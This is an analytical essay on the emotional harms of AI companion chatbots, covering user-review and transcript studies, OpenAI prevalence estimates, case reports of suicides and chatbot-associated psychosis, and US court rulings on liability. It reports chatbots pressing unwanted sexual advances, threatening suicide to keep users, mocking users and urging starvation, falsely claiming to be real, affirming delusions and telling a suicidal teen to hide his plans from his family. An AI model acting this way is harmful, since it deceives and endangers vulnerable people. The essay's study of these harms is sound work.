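More than a third of the 483 reviews detailed enough to classify described the chatbot persisting after the user refused. One user wrote that Replika "attempted to have sex with me after I said no several times". Others had tried the app's tools, such as voting a reply down or telling the chatbot to stop. One had set the relationship to "brother" to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Some people who had paid for a romantic partner also complained that they got simulated assaults instead of romance.

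In the complaints about subscriptions, Replika typically steered the chat towards sex or sent a blurred photo, and the app then asked for payment to continue or unblur it. One user received such an offer in the seventh message, with the companion saying it had "missed" them. This is the clearest case in these records of an intimate message leading directly to a sale. A review can't establish that anyone at the company designed the sequence, but the company did decide what to put behind the paywall.

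The timing of the complaints also suggests that the product helped cause the advances. Complaints became more common around September 2022, when the app began letting companions send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December, when it extended erotic selfies to male characters. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. User provocation alone would not obviously explain why complaints followed the release of features, though press coverage and an influx of new users may explain some of the rise.

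Most reviewers described discomfort, disgust or disappointment, but a few reported much stronger reactions. One had panic attacks and sleepless nights after Replika wrote that it would chase them. Others were frightened when it wrote that it was watching them through their phone's camera. These claims were probably inventions of the language model, but they still frightened people because users can't easily check whether an app is watching them. In 21 reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors.

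Many of the people who complained knew Replika was a program, said no and used the settings, but the messages kept coming. Their complaints weaken the argument that users can protect themselves because they know they are talking to a program. They could still delete the app, and some did, but for someone with nobody else to talk to, that also meant giving up a source of support. In 24 reviews, people described coming to Replika for support and getting sexual messages instead. One long-standing user remembered an earlier version as a listener "when I had no one else".

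### Jealousy that users ask for and jealousy they don't

Many people choose a possessive character, so a possessive message doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected user-written descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI characters. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random, along with 2,078 Reddit posts about the app.

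The researchers found that many users wanted romantic role-play with young, masculine characters who hold power over them, much as in romantic fiction. A substantial number of the intimate descriptions involved violence or unequal power, for example by making the user the character's assistant. The popular characters in the sample had a median of nearly 29 million message exchanges, compared with about 800 for the randomly selected ones. In the Reddit posts, some users complained that characters became too sexual or violent, but many complained that they weren't sexual or violent enough.

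The researchers read the chatbots' descriptions, not their conversations, so they learned what the creators wanted, which may differ from what the chatbots wrote. Even so, their findings suggest that not every jealous line should be counted as abuse. Someone who opens "possessive boyfriend", a Character.AI character that Knox and colleagues mention, has asked for jealousy and may enjoy it as they would in a novel.

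Some users get possessive replies without asking for them. Knox and colleagues cite a Reddit thread in which Replika users compared possessive companions, including one that had repeatedly told its user it preferred that they not date anyone else. In the screenshots that Zhang and colleagues studied, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" In the farewell audit, companions sent possessive replies after only four exchanges with a new user.

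In the most extreme example, an AI companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports this case from interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions begged for love, started arguments or pushed unwanted sexual interactions.

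The suicide threat exploits the user's reluctance to be responsible for a death, even though a program can't die by suicide. People whose partners make such threats often stay for that reason. The user in this case had asked for a romance, but that doesn't mean they agreed to be threatened for trying to end it. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their companions, and 16 interviews are too few to show how common such threats are.

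A user who asks for a character has therefore not consented to every message it sends. A reader of a dark romance can close the book without the hero trying to stop her. Similarly, a companion could be jealous within the story but would stop playing the character as soon as the user stepped outside the story to say that she was uncomfortable or leaving. The harassment reviews suggest that Replika often failed to do this.

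### Kind words that can do harm

Warm messages that the user is glad to receive are harder to judge than harassment and threats. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in complete chat transcripts donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. After removing transcripts that were purely fictional role-play, they had 114 from 110 people.

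Three to five researchers read each transcript and marked individual messages, keeping only the labels a majority accepted. They looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm they could connect to the AI relationship. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

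The 63.2% figure is alarmingly high mainly because it counts some ordinary behaviours. The most common was treating the chatbot as a real companion, which included asking a character about its life as a spy. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 16 of the 114 transcripts, and signs that the user no longer needed to talk to other people appeared in five. Five very intense transcripts accounted for about 61% of the messages with reliance behaviours.

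One woman's chats with a companion called Alaric show how affection can hurt. When Alaric told her how much it supported and admired her, she replied that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. At another point she wrote that Alaric didn't seem to care whether she came back. She also credited it with saving her life. The harm and the help came from the same affectionate relationship, so a simple count of harmful and helpful messages would not describe it well.

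Another user talked to a companion called Lexa about her stepfather and infidelity in her own relationship. Lexa encouraged her to seek help from other people, and she said that talking had brought her relief. But when Lexa suggested a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers recorded her distress as harm, though many counsellors would have made the same suggestion. Some of the 12 cases of harm may therefore reflect users' difficult circumstances more than poor replies from their companions.

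Nguyen and colleagues also report that dependence often accompanied the reliance behaviours, but this is partly because they list dependence as both a behaviour and a harm. The transcripts are stronger evidence that people can rely on a companion without visible harm, since most of those who relied on one showed none.

Teenagers describe a similar mixture in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The researchers used keywords and GPT-4o-mini to search 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Software then extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts and grouped them by subject, and two researchers read the groups and organised them into seven themes. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The search also deliberately favoured posts about dependence and distress, so the size of each theme doesn't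 show how common those problems are among teenagers.

Many posts describe benefits. One teenager tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and found it less awkward than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Several found it easier to describe panic or painful memories through a fictional scene than directly.

Others describe harm from the same qualities. One wrote that a chatbot gave them so much of what they wanted that real people struggled to meet their expectations. Another knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Some gave up sleep or studying for exams to keep chatting. Chatbots also sent hostile or sexual replies, including when playing characters that users had set up as parents, but the guilt and lost sleep didn't depend on those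 replies.

A companion can also fail a distressed user by gradually becoming less helpful. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 47,000 messages. Some came from 145 donated Character.AI and Replika transcripts, and the rest from a study where 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Another AI model labeled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, such as distress or a belief about oneself, and each reply by type, such as advice, a question or agreement. In a check of 300 exchanges, the model's labels matched those of two human readers about as well as the readers' labels matched each other.

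The researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. When users expressed inner distress, such as self-doubt, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika tended to ask questions. Character.AI showed no consistent pattern, probably because its transcripts came from many different characters. GPT-4.1 agreed with users far more often when they stated a belief than at other times, though it still asked questions more often than it agreed.

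Over the four weeks, the probability that GPT-4.1 would answer inner distress with a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set a limit, referred the user elsewhere or disagreed became more common, though very little of the increase came from disagreements. Chu and colleagues see this as gradual disengagement from people in distress, which is possible. But the chatbot also remembered earlier sessions, so it may have needed to ask less, and a referral to outside help may be exactly what someone in distress needs. The study measured only what the chatbot wrote, not whether users were better or worse off for it.

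### What a company can count

Posts, reviews and donated transcripts all leave out people who never share anything. Only the companies can search everyone's conversations. In the project that included the month-long ChatGPT trial, OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without having people read them. Such content was rare overall, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of it. Reliance behaviours were similarly concentrated in the donated transcripts, where five people's chats contained most of them. The OpenAI analysis focused on voice conversations, so it is a weaker guide to typed ones.

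In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. In a given week, about 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first two groups may overlap.

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

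0.15% × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

So about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment, and the same number had conversations about suicidal plans or intent. The figure for psychosis or mania was about 560,000. The totals over a year would be higher unless the same people appeared every week. Signs of attachment appeared in about 0.03% of messages, so a company can make the same problem look five times smaller by counting messages instead of people.

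None of these numbers shows that ChatGPT caused users' problems. With so many users, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any week, and they may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. Some may have had no one else to talk to at the time. OpenAI's estimates count signs of trouble in what users write, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's replies helped.

A classifier can also miss people. Someone who has stopped seeing her friends may never mention it to the chatbot. When Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could find the 14 reliance behaviours in their transcripts, the models detected 12 reasonably well in at least one version of the test. They found no cases of the other two, compulsively returning to the chatbot and no longer needing to talk to other people. The sample contained only six instances of these two behaviours combined, but they are among the clearest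 signs that a companion is replacing other parts of someone's life.

Rare problems are also easy to overcount. Suppose that 15 of every 10,000 users are over-attached, and that a classifier finds 12 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 22 people, and nearly half of them won't be over-attached. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably. Outside researchers can't work out the size of the error without access to the conversations.

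## Individual cases: deaths, delusions, humiliation and false romance

Families, doctors and lawyers sometimes find out what happened to a person by reading that person's chats afterwards. They learn far more about that person than they could from a survey or a company's count of troubled conversations, but they tend to read with a purpose. A complaint, which opens a lawsuit, contains one side's allegations and the messages that best support them, so its quotations can be accurate and still give a misleading impression of the whole conversation.

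### Sewell Setzer and a romantic persona

Sewell Setzer III was a 14-year-old from Florida who talked for months to a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to the character and increasingly isolated. She also alleged that Character.AI had marketed a "dangerous and untested" product without adequate safeguards.

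According to the complaint, he expressed suicidal thoughts in his last conversations, and the character told him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". Those words are more ambiguous than the usual summary of the allegation, that a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. The model was probably continuing a love story in which an absent partner returns. The New York Times, whose reporter saw some of the chats, described an earlier exchange in which the character told him not to talk about suicide and said it would die if it lost him.

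Neither reply is hostile, and the earlier one argues against suicide. But both continued the romance when he needed someone to step out of it. A human girlfriend who received such a message could have phoned his mother, but the chatbot only replied in character as the queen. A boy who was thinking about death could easily read "come home" as an invitation to die, even though other people would not.

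Character.AI said that it was heartbroken and announced new safety measures. The app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and The New York Times reported that the user knew the character wasn't real, so in his case that knowledge did not prevent the attachment. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled the case in January 2026, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). The mother's account therefore remains an allegation, though it quotes real messages.

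### Adam Raine and his family

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, using the chat logs as evidence. Adam had been talking to GPT-4o, a model that other users later campaigned to keep.

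His parents allege, among other grave claims, that ChatGPT gave him information about methods. The allegation most relevant to emotional harm is that it came between him and his family. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only the version of him he let his brother see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

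The message about his brother presented a program as a better confidant than people who could have physically protected him, though it might pass for sympathy in another conversation. The advice about his room is worse, because he had described a way for his family to rescue him and ChatGPT advised against it.

OpenAI called his death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also said that he had looked for information elsewhere, bypassed warnings by pretending he was creating a character, and violated the terms of use. According to OpenAI, he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life and been ignored, which complicates the claim that ChatGPT drew him away from a supportive family.

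These accounts are partly compatible, because over several months ChatGPT could have both recommended help 100 times and discouraged him from talking to his parents. Even according to the complaint, ChatGPT repeatedly advised him to seek help. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which would explain how one log could contain both kinds of message. The number of referrals means little unless we also know what ChatGPT wrote straight after them. Each side has chosen its examples from the same log, and only the full sequence of messages would show which kind of reply was more typical of his last weeks.

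### Users whom chatbots mocked in Kentucky's complaint

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), first filed with many of its specific allegations blacked out, calls the app defective and alleges that it preys on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October, and Horwitz reports that it gives examples from 2025.

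One chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and urged them to starve themselves to lose weight. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-injury. In March 2025 someone emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and told them to kill themselves.

The first example is a plain case of humiliation. The user had revealed what they were ashamed of, and the chatbot confirmed it in very crude terms. A stranger shouting an insult in the street would have had to guess what would hurt. The chatbot then recommended something dangerous as a remedy for the shame.

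This is also the least documented of the five. The users are anonymous, and the published examples don't show what happened to them afterwards. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing doesn't give everyone's age, though the state alleges that some were children. Users can create characters on the app, so someone may have written one of these chatbots to be a bully. A user may also have been testing its limits. In either case the insults could have been part of a game, but the advice to starve would still be unsafe for someone who was really unhappy with their body. The email is better evidence that the words were unwelcome, because the person who received them complained.

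Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted examples, but it has said that it prioritises users' safety. In January WKMS (2026), a public radio station, quoted a reply to the suit in which the company promised to "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety". Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports failing to get similar replies from the app in October 2026. One journalist's brief test is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025, particularly since the company had added crisis tools and restricted minors' chats before the test. Coleman argues that children can evade the restriction by entering a false date of birth. The company, which is in bankruptcy proceedings, warns in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the app will close unless a suitable buyer comes forward.

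### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke several years earlier. In early 2025 he began having episodes of confusion. He was also exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta offered on Messenger. The chatbot's messages repeatedly said that Billie was real and invited him to visit her at an address in New York.

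His family tried and failed to talk him out of the trip. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March 2025, after three days on life support.

The family gave the transcript to Reuters, so the evidence for what the chatbot wrote is stronger than in a case that rests on excerpts in a complaint. Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real. It said only that Billie was not, and did not claim to be, Kendall Jenner, the celebrity associated with an earlier version of the persona.

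The chat carried a label identifying the messages as AI-generated, but the messages themselves said they were not. They were also affectionate and addressed to the man personally. Anyone who relies on the label has to explain why a confused man should have believed it over the messages. The argument that users know they are talking to a program therefore fails in this case.

This case also differs from the others in that the messages themselves need not have hurt him. He seems to have wanted to go. The danger came from a false belief and from what he did because of it. Under Scanlon's early theory of free speech, the state could not use that kind of harm as a reason to restrict speech. But Scanlon was thinking of listeners who could weigh what they heard, and Wongbandue's ability to do that was impaired.

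The link between the words and the journey is unusually direct, because he had no reason to travel to that address without the invitation. Nobody could have predicted his accidental fall in detail, but a company can foresee that some people will accept an invitation from a persona that insists it is real, and that some of them will be frail.

### A woman looking for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, called Ms. A. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had no history of psychosis, or losing touch with reality. She had worked with language models and understood how they operate.

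She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept asking through another sleepless night, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming available.

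As she grew more convinced, ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

The delusions came back three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had returned to long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had slept badly while travelling. She found the newer model, GPT-5, "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this second episode supports the view that the chatbot's involvement was coincidental. But after reading the log, they concluded that the chatbot had helped the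 first delusions to form, which a television does not do when a patient believes it is sending her messages.

That is a clinical judgement by psychiatrists who could compare the transcript with her medical history. Medical case reports do not normally include a company's reply, but OpenAI said in October 2025 that 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors had written responses for ChatGPT to use when users show signs of a mental health emergency.

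### What "AI psychosis" means

Newspapers call such episodes "AI psychosis". According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the illness. Neither term is a formal diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, argues that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

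The label also covers patients with very different histories. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already had psychosis and used a chatbot more during treatment that had helped him only a little. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever, a fast heartbeat and fluctuating confusion when she arrived at hospital, which can all be signs of a physical illness.

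Even when something else caused the illness, a chatbot may make it harder to treat. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs at an event. He gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it suggested that he had too much insight into his condition to be manic.

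ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took at the event are the more likely cause of his illness. His doctors made "no ChatGPT" part of his care plan. He later said he had started to ignore his family, friends and doctors. When he tried the same prompt in a different language model, it suggested that he speak to a health professional. This suggests that a bad answer to his question was avoidable, though one later test can't show how the other model would have behaved throughout a long conversation.

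### What a single case can prove

A complete transcript can prove that a program sent certain words to a certain person. One authentic example is enough to refute the claim that a companion never writes such things, or that its safeguards always work. The order of the messages can also suggest a mechanism. Ms. A brought up the idea that her brother had left an AI version of himself before the chatbot encouraged it, which suggests that the chatbot strengthened an existing idea rather than introducing a new one.

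A case can't establish how often such harm occurs. Suicides receive attention when a family finds disturbing messages and goes to a lawyer or a reporter, and nobody collects the uneventful chats for comparison. Some overlap between chatbot use and suicide would also occur by chance. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If those users died at the same rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths would be:

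9 / 100,000 × 800,000,000 = 72,000 a year

This figure is rough because the users differ from the world's population in age and nationality. Still, many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT, and some will have told it about their distress. Finding such a conversation on someone's phone is not evidence that it caused the death. But coincidence cannot explain what the chatbot wrote, and it does not excuse advising a boy to keep his family from finding out.

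It is also hard to tell from one case what would have happened without the chatbot. Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient sometimes check whether the symptoms disappear when she stops taking it and return when she starts again. Ms. A similarly recovered in hospital and relapsed after going back to ChatGPT, but before the relapse she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and lost sleep. Any of these could have contributed. Shah and Morrin's patient improved after his doctors restricted his chatbot use, treated him and helped him sleep, but he had also stopped taking drugs, so it is unclear which of these changes helped.

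Some cases are harder to trace to a chatbot than others. Wongbandue's journey is easy to trace to a chatbot's invitation, while Adam Raine's death followed years of suicidal thoughts and months of conversation with a chatbot. In Kentucky's examples, the outcome is unknown. A list of deaths that journalists have linked to chatbots therefore isn't a count of deaths that chatbots caused.

### Being vulnerable and being harmed

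The most common reply to these cases is that the person was already vulnerable, and there is usually evidence for this. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, Wongbandue had had a stroke, and Ms. A had several risk factors. A therapist diagnosed Sewell Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder, but only after he had started using Character.AI, so the diagnosis could partly reflect the effects of the chats.

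The argument is correct that a chatbot shouldn't be blamed for everything that followed a conversation. The 19-year-old's psychosis began before his chatbot use increased, and Ms. A's second episode needed little encouragement from ChatGPT. But people who make this argument often wrongly infer from a person's vulnerability that the chatbot's words had no effect.

Suppose an app has 5,000 users who are prone to a severe crisis and 100,000 who are not. Without harmful messages, 2% of the first group and 0.01% of the second would have a crisis in a given year, which makes 100 and 10 people. About 91% of those in crisis would be from the vulnerable group. If harmful messages doubled everyone's risk, the numbers would rise to 200 and 20, and the vulnerable group would still make up about 91%. So knowing that most victims were already vulnerable doesn't tell us whether the messages caused half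 of the crises or none of them.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop when a user's vulnerabilities interact with features of the chatbot such as sycophancy and false information. If that is right, it makes little sense to attribute the illness to the person alone or the program alone. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who did not treat Ms. A, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of her delusions. That is plausible, and the chatbot could still have been one of several causes.

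Some people may also become ill without a prior condition. In 2026 psychiatrists in Denmark described a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug abuse. He became manic during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use and believed that he belonged to a secret movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. He was certain that he would not have become ill without it, and his doctors agreed but acknowledged that they couldn't know. He was under strain at the time, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family, but if that counts as vulnerability, most people will be vulnerable at some point.

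Vulnerability also doesn't always excuse the company, because people often tell a companion directly that they are suicidal. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages repeatedly and that the company did nothing. If that is true, his condition was a reason for the company to take more care.

Pierre and colleagues suggest that greater AI literacy among users could help prevent such episodes. In a letter replying to them, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla objects to putting the burden on users. Ms. A's case supports the objection, because she knew a good deal about language models and became ill anyway.

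### People who say a companion saved them

Unlike a death, a suicide that a companion helped to prevent leaves no record unless the person mentions it. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty, or 3%, volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The woman whose chats with Alaric were studied by Nguyen and colleagues also credited her companion with saving her life.

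These reports have much the same weakness as the cases of harm. The students can't know what they would have done without Replika, and a friend, a helpline or another night's sleep might have had the same effect. The survey also covered current users, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because the app hurt them, and anyone who had died. But people's own accounts of why they are still alive deserve serious attention. Someone who accepts the Danish student's belief that ChatGPT made him ill can't dismiss these thirty students' accounts just because they are self-reported.

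The reported benefits and harms can't be weighed directly against each other. Thirty students in one survey and a handful of deaths in the news come from different products and different groups of people, and neither gives a rate for users in general. Companions may well have prevented some suicides and contributed to others. The same program may even do both, since OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents cite the same chat log, OpenAI for its many referrals to help and his parents as evidence against the company.

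The reports of averted suicide are a strong argument against simply taking companions away from people who rely on them, but a much weaker defence of the messages in these cases. The test from Knox and colleagues also requires comparing those messages with what a better-designed companion would write. A program can answer a frightened person in the middle of the night without claiming to be a real woman, mocking the person's body or advising them to hide their plans from their family.

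## How courts and legislators treat harmful chatbot speech

Several of the families in these cases sued. To win, they have to show that the message, or the product that sent it, fits a recognised legal claim. Proof that a chatbot wrote something terrible to someone who later came to harm is not enough on its own. Judges developed most of the recognised claims for human speakers.

### What the law requires of a human speaker

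Courts have long made people pay for pain they caused with words alone. In an English case of 1897, *Wilkinson v Downton*, a man told a woman as a practical joke that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. The shock made her seriously ill, and the court held the joker liable although he had never touched her. American courts recognise a similar claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, the person suing must show four things:

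1. The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly.
2. The conduct was extreme and outrageous.
3. It caused the person's emotional distress.
4. The distress was severe.

Most claims about words fail on the second point. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, excludes mere insults, indignities and annoyances. But it adds that conduct can become outrageous because the speaker knows the other person is unusually vulnerable. A man who knows that a girl has an eating disorder and tells her every night to starve herself might be liable, while a stranger who shouts "whale" at her in the street is not. A companion that stores what its user has confided is more like the man than the stranger.

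The standard for criminal liability is higher. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 over the suicide of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. She was 17 and he was 18 when he died. Roy had become frightened and broken off his attempt, but Carter, knowing how afraid he was, told him over the phone to go back and called nobody for help. The judge convicted her for this and not for her earlier texts, which had repeatedly urged Roy to kill himself, because Roy had broken off the attempt after she sent them. The crime requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death, meaning the person chose to act in a way that was highly likely to cause substantial harm. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected Carter's free speech defence because her words were the means of committing the crime.

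Minnesota's highest court took a different approach in 2014, in the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and encouraged people to die. The court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, because they covered too much protected speech. It kept the ban on assisting suicide and counted instructions about methods as assistance. If other courts follow this ruling, the allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine information about methods has a stronger legal basis than the allegation that it came between him and his family.

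Both the civil claim and the crime depend on a speaker's state of mind. A chatbot is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and no employee of the company wrote the message or knew about it. A company can be reckless in releasing a product it knows is dangerous, but that is a different wrong from urging a particular boy to die. The company also can't easily blame the program. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars for the chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares. The case is an early example of a company paying for what its chatbot wrote, though the harm was financial rather than emotional.

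### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued mainly on the claim that the product was defective, which requires less proof of intent. Character.AI, its founders and Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Anne Conway ruled on their motions in May 2025 (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*). At this stage, a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

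The companies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no such rights. But people also have a right to receive speech, and she let the company assert that right for its users. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who were barred from buying its beer.

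The companies still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that it was. They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said the question was how the two were similar. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that when a platform's owners hand decisions to an AI tool, it may be that no human has made an expressive choice.

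Conway left open whether chatbot text is speech, although people sometimes describe her order as ruling that it is not. Her reasoning suggests that a sentence counts as speech only if somebody is expressing something through it. Philosophers have a similar dispute over whether a program can assert anything, but in court the answer may decide whether a family can sue.

The companies also argued that the app was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product defect claims. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected such claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app's design had distracted the driver, a Florida court treated the app as a product. Conway followed this distinction and treated Character.AI as a product where the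 claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it.

Some of Garcia's complaints are clearly about design, such as the failure to check ages and the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content. Others are harder to classify, such as her objection that characters imitate human mannerisms, for example by writing "Uhm" or stuttering to seem nervous. The company chose to build characters this way, but the mannerisms consist entirely of words. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that is enough, a lawyer could redescribe almost any cruel message as a design defect, since some filter would have stopped it. A manipulative goodbye is similarly hard to classify, because the training that favours it is a design choice but the user sees only words.

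Most of the other claims survived too. Conway held that the company could owe users a duty of care because, according to the complaint, it released an app it knew was risky, and it could control the risk. She also allowed a claim for deceptive trade practices, partly because many characters allegedly insisted they were real people. That claim required Garcia to allege that the deception affected her son, which she did, although The New York Times reported that he knew the character wasn't real.

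Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, for two reasons. The messages went to Sewell and not to his mother, who was not present, and nobody had alleged offensive physical contact, which she said outrageous conduct "typically requires". A user who sued over messages sent to him could overcome the first reason. The second would defeat nearly every claim about text and is hard to reconcile with the English joker's case, though courts outside Florida need not follow her reasoning. The case continued under rules written with products like cars and water heaters in mind, even though the claim that judges devised for emotional pain had failed.

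### The free-speech reply

Character.AI warned in a motion, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, that holding it liable would infringe the free-speech rights of its millions of users, including their right to read what the characters write. This argument does not depend on chatbots having rights. Most of these users have never come to harm, and many adults want the dark or romantic stories that a cautious company would remove. *free speech or culpable conduct*, from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, points out that this objection applied partly because Garcia sought a court order that would fundamentally alter the chatbots, in addition to compensation.

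Precedent favored the companies. AEI describes a "mountain" of cases in which courts dismissed claims that speech had led to a death, including the suicides of minors. In 1988, for example, a California court rejected a claim against Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records. Speech loses protection if it falls into a narrow category such as incitement, which covers only words intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A love story with an ambiguous line about coming home falls far short of that standard.

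A 2020 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Florida may help the companies even more. The court struck down local bans on therapists using talk therapy to change children's sexual orientation, although officials considered the therapy harmful. If a paid therapist's words to a child have that much protection, it's not obvious why a character's words should have less. The likely difference is that a therapist has something to express, which returns to the question Conway left open.

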